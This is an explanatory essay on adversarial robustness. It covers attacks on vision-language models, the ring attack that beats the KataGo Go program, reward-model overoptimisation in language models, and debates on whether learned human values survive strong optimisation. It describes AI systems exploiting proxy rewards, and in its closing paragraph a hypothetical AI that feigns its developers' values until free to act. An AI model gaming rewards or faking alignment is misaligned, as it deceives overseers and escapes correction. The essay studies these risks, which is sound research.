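The low scores on unaltered ImageNet partly reflect the format, since the chatbots had to label several pictures at a time from a long list. The drops in accuracy on corrupted images are more informative. GPT-4o lost about 15 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 22. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 25 points, from 76% to 51%, in Yin and colleagues' 2019 tests, which used a slightly different set of corruptions. The chatbot figures date from mid-2025 and don't represent the best models now, since all the chatbots in the table have had several successors.

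*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on a wider set of corruptions. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, most mild corruptions lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point, but a few lowered it by up to 10.8 points. How bad a picture looked poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Slight glass blur or resizing artefacts could do as much harm as heavy JPEG compression. Some of the worst ordinary failures thus come from small changes that matter little to people, as with adversarial examples, but routine image software can cause these changes.

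Attacks on models of this kind still work, but their success rates vary widely between models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports success rates of 25% to 46% for some earlier attacks on openly available models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested a harder task, making small models give an answer the attacker chose while keeping the changes hard to see. FastVLM was moderately vulnerable, with success rates of 26% or more. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small changes but not larger ones, and the attack on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded only about 2% of the time, however large the allowed changes were. As with the defences that masked their gradients, a low success rate for one attack could mean that the model is robust or that the attack doesn't suit it.

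Larger commercial models are also vulnerable to attack. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, a 2025 paper that *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites, reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 without access to their weights. GPT-4o had handled corruptions better than the other chatbots in Ramachandran and colleagues' test, so its performance there did not indicate how easily an attacker could fool it.

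Protection against attacks doesn't guarantee good behaviour under blur. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example using LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, with versions of CLIP's image encoder that are hardened against attacks. With slight glass blur, all the versions led to the caption "A table with a vase of flowers on it." As the blur increased, the flowers and then the table disappeared from the captions, and with one encoder LLaVA eventually described a window with a person's reflection. This is only one picture, and people would also struggle with heavy glass blur, but the captions remained fluent and specific even when they were no longer true.

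### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Ordinary performance and worst-case performance can diverge widely in the game of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It judges positions with a neural network and searches ahead from them. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move, and some versions are superhuman with as few as 64 visits.

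In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move, and could still win when KataGo used up to 10 million. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo seemed not to respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

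Such rings rarely matter in normal games, so KataGo had little training in judging them correctly, despite years of self-play. People can learn to defend against the trick after a short explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore expected Go to be a good setting for building a robust system. The program is also far stronger than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and accurate play needn't conflict with robust play. They tested three defences.

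KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions containing rings. The resulting network defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds.

| Defended version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
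|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions added (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions added (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

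The defences helped somewhat, since attackers won less often when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the attacker in the second row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But new attackers took little computation to produce. The one in the last row needed less than 5% of what had gone into the defended network. The gift attack, which didn't use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering.

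The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that other superhuman Go programs share the weakness, and those programs all used convolutional networks. The transformer version reached professional level but lost to the same kind of ring attack, so the convolutional design can't be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

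After nine rounds, the defender had seen many rings and beaten almost every attacker from earlier rounds, but slightly different rings still fooled it. People find these differences trivial because they understand what makes any ring vulnerable. The network seems to have learned about particular rings without learning a concept that covers them all.

KataGo is still strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes this as the first official series win against the program under those conditions. Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He won by protecting his lead and avoiding fights. He thought KataGo's weakness was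 that it takes no desperate risks when behind, which is different from the weakness the attackers found.

The ring attack, or something like it, may still work on current programs. According to a post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), former world champion Ke Jie said in August that people can now beat top programs by playing chaotically, as if they didn't know the game, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The post doesn't name a current program or include game records, so Tseng and colleagues' 2024 results remain the best evidence.

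### Are larger language models harder to attack?

Howe and colleagues tested in 2025 whether language models, which are more general than Go programs, become more robust as they grow and acquire other abilities. They attacked models of many sizes by adding text to prompts. Without training against attacks, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Using more computation for an attack steadily raised its success rate.

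When trained on adversarial examples, larger models did need fewer of them to become robust, though each example took more computation. In the range tested, attackers still gained more from extra computation than defenders did, but if the trend continues, defenders of large enough models might eventually gain the advantage. That prediction extends well beyond the measurements, as does the predicted ceiling for CIFAR-10. For now, a model's general ability is poor evidence that it will resist an attack.

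### Choosing the test by where the inputs come from

When no attacker is choosing the inputs, the most informative test uses new, unedited examples from the place where the system will work. A hospital should test a scanner's software on its own patients' scans and compare the result with what the software's standard accuracy would predict. Corruption tests help if they include the kinds of damage that occur there, but each kind should be scored separately, because an average can hide a severe weakness to one of them, such as fog. Robust accuracy is of little use here, and a network with zero robust accuracy, such as CLIP, may be the best choice available. The exception is when tiny variations themselves matter, as they do between frames of a video.

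Good performance on natural inputs or against earlier attacks is almost worthless as evidence that a network will withstand an adversary. The December 2023 version of KataGo defended well against the original attacker, then lost most of its games to a new one trained against that version. An informative test measures how often a new attack succeeds when its designer knows the defence, and how much computation the attack needs. The test should also allow anything a real attacker could do, such as putting stickers on a stop sign or playing terrible moves against a Go program.

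An optimiser, such as a program that searches for the design a network scores most highly, can find the same errors as an attacker. Accuracy on photographs or ordinary games is again a poor guide, because the search can reach inputs very unlike natural ones. Robust accuracy is a better guide, but it covers only small changes to natural inputs, and an optimiser isn't limited to small changes. A more direct test is to run the search at increasing strength and have people, or some other independent check, judge the results, to find the point where higher scores stop meaning better results.

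## Would a learned model of human values hold up under optimisation?

Nobody can write down everything that people value, so one plan for making advanced AI safe is to train a network on many examples of human judgement, then have a more powerful system look for actions that the network rates highly. That system might find actions that the network wrongly rates highly, even if nobody intended it to. Adversarial examples suggest that such errors would exist, but realistic generated faces suggest that networks can learn complicated human concepts well.

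### Can more computing power remove the errors?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky criticised researcher Paul Christiano's plans to build powerful AI through a series of learned systems, each helping to train and check the next. By "weird squiggles", Yudkowsky meant inputs that look typical of the training data but make the network depart from what its trainers intended. He didn't think any feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. He predicted that by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence with machine learning, nobody would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles for a powerful intelligence to find.

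Christiano guessed that labelling every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than labelling most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

So far, the evidence is compatible with both predictions. Yudkowsky expected the problem to remain unsolved when companies began trying to build general AI. They are now trying, and the best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack. Christiano didn't set a deadline, and robust accuracy has risen with scale, as he expected. But Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that matching people through scale alone would take a very large amount of compute, even on these tiny photographs.

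Christiano also questioned whether a network has to reproduce human judgement exactly. If a system starts to produce unusual inputs, its developers can train it on them, so ordinary errors need not accumulate. Retraining can't fix an error that nobody can undo, so he hoped to train networks to keep a wide safety margin around anything that might be irreversibly destructive. A network could keep to that margin even if it were wrong about many details of human values.

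Another participant doubted that this would work for large tasks. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision it makes. Its bad decisions would also tend to go wrong in the same way, so they wouldn't cancel out.

The safety margin also needs testing, and Christiano proposed having a capable overseer search repeatedly for inputs that make the system behave badly. The overseer can be imperfect if its searches are independent. If each has a 90% chance of finding an existing failure, five will all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if the overseer consistently overlooks one kind of failure, every search may miss it. KataGo's defender had this problem. After nine rounds of training against attackers, an attacker could still beat it using a slightly different ring.

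### Faces, noses and boredom

In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. If an AI's goals included everything people care about except an aversion to boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this example removes a whole component of human values, which is an unlikely error for a system that learns from data. A face without a nose doesn't look normal either, but face generators almost never leave the nose off. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person listing human values might forget to include an aversion to boredom.

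Grace also argued that a small error may be acceptable. People's values already differ, so if an AI's values are no further from yours than another person's are, the AI might not make the future any worse than you should already expect. Grace expected more training data to reduce d, the distance between the values people intend a system to learn and the values it learns.

Whether d is small depends on how we measure it. Gilmer and colleagues' simple sphere network was almost perfect on average but completely wrong at some very rare points. A learned model of human values could likewise leave nothing out, differ very little from our judgement on average, and still give its highest score to something terrible.

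Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar objection. He said he would be impressed when the picture that a system scores as most face-like looks human. Others replied that face generators draw samples from the range of pictures they learned, rather than searching for the most face-like one, and that the samples look fine. One participant set a StyleGAN2 generator's latent code to zero, the most probable point in the latent space, and got an ordinary face.

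The most probable picture is not necessarily the most face-like one, though. Similarly, the most probable essay might just repeat a common word, so someone who wants an excellent essay needs a way to recognise excellence that still works on essays unlike any in the training data. The closest equivalent in a GAN is the discriminator. Several participants expected that searching for the picture it rates most highly would produce something horrifying, though one of them admitted not having tried it.

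Experiments with classifiers only partly support Soares. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for high-scoring images, they got static from an ordinary network but some recognisable animals from one of the most robust ones. Whether a high-scoring image looks right therefore depends on how the network was trained, and realistic samples from a generator don't show whether it will.

### From images to values

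In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis accepts Grace's point about missing components. Language models, for example, put size before colour when ordering English adjectives, although nobody programmed the rule. But Davis adds that a function can judge almost every natural input correctly and still be unsafe to use to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones.

Davis was nevertheless cautiously hopeful in 2024. Gaziv and colleagues had found that attacks on robust networks also change what people see. This suggested to Davis that better training, perhaps with much more computing power, could remove most squiggles. But the failure of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence later that year showed that a network can share some patterns with people and still have many other errors.

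A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that adversarial training might not carry over from images to values at all. It needs two things that image researchers usually take for granted:

- **A list of permitted attacks.** In image research, this is the perturbation budget. A superintelligent system that can rearrange the world has no such limit, so the trainer doesn't know what to defend against.
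- **Correct labels for the attacked examples.** Researchers assume that a slightly altered cat is still a cat. There is no similar rule for unfamiliar situations, where a small physical change might matter a great deal morally. Asking people about each situation would be slow, and their own judgement may have adversarial examples too.

Progress on the second problem seems harder to measure, because finding more attacks can at least improve a defence, while a network trained on wrong labels learns the wrong values. With Christiano's safety margin, the labels would not need to be as exact, but people would still have to recognise the catastrophes.

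Pressman's 2025 essay is more optimistic about what networks learn. It distinguishes an AI that fills the universe with something meaningless from one that grew out of a model trained on human culture and has humanlike representations of what is rewarding. Pressman clearly considers human extinction terrible, but argues that even if the second kind of AI caused it, the future it built might be worth something like 70% of the best we could have made, a figure assumed for the sake of argument. As evidence that networks learn concepts, Pressman points out that generated images follow changes in a prompt. That evidence comes from sampling, so it doesn't show how well those concepts would survive a search for the highest score.

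Salvatore and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from adversarial examples. They warn that getting AI to behave well across an exponentially large range of images and texts may be even harder than getting a classifier to label images correctly, which researchers have failed to do for over a decade. This warning is reasonable for systems that have to be right on every input, but it has less force if a system can avoid most unfamiliar inputs or be wrong about them without causing serious harm.

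### Sampling and maximising

Much of the disagreement comes down to how a system uses its concept. Suppose a generator produces the output x with probability π₀(x), and a learned model of human values gives it the score r(x). We can combine them by making high-scoring outputs more probable:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If λ is 0, the system draws ordinary samples and ignores the score. As λ grows, it increasingly produces only the outputs with the highest scores. The generator and the score stay the same throughout.

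Suppose the score gives 10 to one type of terrible output and 0 to everything else. The generator produces the terrible type with probability 10⁻²⁰, so no ordinary test would find it. This type makes up only about 0.2% of outputs at λ = 4, but 98% at λ = 5. A system can therefore seem safe as its developers gradually increase the optimisation, then fail suddenly.

Staying close to the generator's ordinary outputs prevents this, and some participants in the debate over Grace's argument saw that as the solution. A diffusion model can already combine a generator with a classifier in this way, so a planning system might combine a model of realistic futures with a model of good ones. Another participant replied that this gives up some quality to keep plans typical. A plan for doing something unprecedented, such as curing a disease that nobody has cured, has to be unusual. Someone else suggested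 retraining the generator on its own successful plans, so that new kinds of plans become typical over time. But this also moves the system away from the situations in which people checked its values.

### Picking the best of many samples

The simplest way to optimise a language model's answers is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a question, a scoring network rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. Researchers measure how far this moves the model from its ordinary behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

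log(probability of the answer after optimisation / probability before)

over the answers that the optimised system gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, we can calculate this exactly. Let u be the share of ordinary answers that score below the chosen one. Choosing the best of n makes an answer at position u more probable by a factor of n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u for the chosen answer is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

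KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many samples add only about 2.3 nats.

Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scoring network scores nearly all of them without error. But one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that lowers its true quality to −5 and causes the network to give it the highest possible score.

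| Number of samples | KL divergence in nats | Chance of choosing a flawed answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | −1.7 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | Over 99.9% | −5.0 |

The scoring network is equally accurate in every row, but it works very well for choosing among 100 answers and very badly for choosing among 100,000.

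### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

Researchers can measure this effect in language models, because developers already train them using learned models of human preferences, called reward models. A reward model is a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Developers then optimise a language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores.

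To see whether the answers really improve, researchers would need a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with another reward model:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion weights and treat its scores as the truth. They called this the gold model.
2. Have it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better.
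3. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons and keep the rest for testing. These are the proxies.
4. Optimise a policy's answers for a proxy's score, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. Measure the gold score as the optimisation gets stronger.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

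- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors counteract that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

The formulas also imply how much optimisation it takes to lose all the benefit. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and returns to its starting value at 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

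These declines are gentler than the one in the made-up table, but random error in the proxy can't explain them. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with average 0. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true score is then

proxy score × Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise)).

If the true score and the noise have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score and the other half is noise, so more optimisation never makes the answers worse. Since the gold scores did fall, either the noise had a different distribution or the proxies had another kind of error, such as overrating unusual answers.

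KL divergence is also an unreliable way to compare the danger of different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they point out that a well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while using little of it. If an ordinary policy produces the earlier flaw with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, best-of-1,000 would select it at most once in 10¹⁷ attempts. But a policy aimed directly at the flaw could produce it about 14% of the time with the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats, much as an adversarial perturbation can cause errors that random noise of the same size rarely does.

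The gold model is itself a network, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the policy may find answers that both the proxy and the gold model score too highly. The gold score would then rise even though people would think the answers were getting worse. Optimisation may therefore start to do harm by human standards sooner than the experiment suggests.

### Do better reward models resist longer?

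In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size of reward model, while β fell roughly with the logarithm of the size. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak gold score from 7.4 to 20 nats and raise it by about a third. But because the trend is logarithmic, each equal reduction in β requires multiplying the size of the reward model.

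More comparisons helped too, once there were at least about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same data four times did not improve the gold score, while four times as much new data made a substantial difference.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable system automatically finds more errors. However, the comparison covers only two sizes of a GPT-3-era model, and neither policy was planning how to get a high score.

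Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion weights served as the gold model, and the proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. For each of 1,000 questions, a language model wrote 600 answers, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers found that the improvement in gold score grows roughly as

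√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It held for all three sizes of proxy, with and without noise in the comparisons.

Their theory explains why data helps so slowly. Suppose the true scores of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An answer that appears in no comparison could be good or bad, so choosing it brings no expected improvement. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a share p of those suit any particular question. The best that any policy can expect is therefore to find the best of about 2pM answers, which gives an improvement of at most

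σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

If p is one in 1,000, then 300,000 comparisons allow an improvement of up to 3.6σ. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 5.2σ. Past about log(pM) nats, a larger KL budget brings little or no further benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

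The theory treats answers as unrelated to one another, apart from what p allows for. A network that has learned a good concept should be able to judge unseen answers by their similarity to others, and proponents of the continuity view would expect this ability to matter. But the theory closely fits real reward models, which suggests that such generalisation doesn't prevent the slow logarithmic growth. This growth need not end in harm, because in the theory, a suitable proxy makes the improvement level off under stronger optimisation. How a proxy rates unfamiliar answers may therefore matter more than how much data it has.

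Training several reward models and combining their scores can make a proxy more cautious about unfamiliar answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes this because using a larger reward model isn't always feasible. An ensemble can catch errors that only one member makes, like those in Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, but it protects much less against errors that all the members share because they learned from the same data.

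Training a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. Aouad and colleagues note that other researchers saw the same rise and fall with this approach. They also describe a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy reward can't be exploited by optimisation only if it ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true reward. A finite set of comparisons can't guarantee that the rankings will match.

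### What results would favour each side?

The experiments so far cover weak optimisation. Best-of-60,000 applies about 10 nats of optimisation to a single answer. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions in a row, each 0.1 nats away from its ordinary behaviour, applies 100 nats in total. By this measure, that is as selective as choosing the best of about 10⁴⁴ complete runs. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimisation worse, and cite a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that optimises over a large enough range of outcomes very probably causes a catastrophe.

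If Christiano is right, the peak should move steadily outwards as developers train reward models on the answers that fooled earlier versions, even under kinds of search not used in training. If Yudkowsky is right, each hardened reward model should fail against a new search that takes a small fraction of the effort that went into the defence. The Go results look more like the second pattern. Larger training runs have brought real progress for image classifiers, but only against a known and narrow set of attacks.

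Grace's argument would gain most from a version of Soares's challenge applied to values. The test would use the strongest available search to find the answers or plans that a reward model rates most highly, then check whether people still approved of them. If they did, the comparison with faces would be much more convincing.

The judges would also have to be hard to fool. One participant in the debate over faces argued that a strong optimiser would still cause trouble even if many perfect human labellers replaced the learned model. It might create a situation that looks good to the labellers but isn't. A useful experiment would therefore need tasks where people can check the real result later, such as whether a program still works after a year of use.

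### Having a concept and acting on it

Even a perfect concept of human values doesn't make a system pursue them. A confidence trickster may understand very well what the victim wants.

An old argument between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard shows how easily the two questions are confused. Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making happiness, as recognised this way, the goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so the smiley faces wouldn't fool it.

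But the machine could correctly distinguish a molecular smiley from a happy person and still produce the smiley if the recogniser that defines its goal gives it a high score. If developers trained that recogniser early and then fixed it, what the machine later learned about people wouldn't correct it. An AI system could thus have two versions of the same concept, an accurate one that it uses to predict the world and a cruder one that defines its goal.

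Participants in the debate over Grace's argument disagreed about which problem Yudkowsky had considered difficult. In 2008 he had described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". Others recalled years of explaining that an advanced AI would understand human values but not care about them. Progress in learning from data mainly helps with communicating values. It helps with making an AI care about them only if systems acquire good concepts while developers can still shape the systems' goals, and if developers can connect the goals to those concepts.

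Grace describes a case where that connection fails. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want until it is free to act on its own. Its concept of human values could be smooth, complete and resistant to every attack, because it would need a good one to keep pretending.
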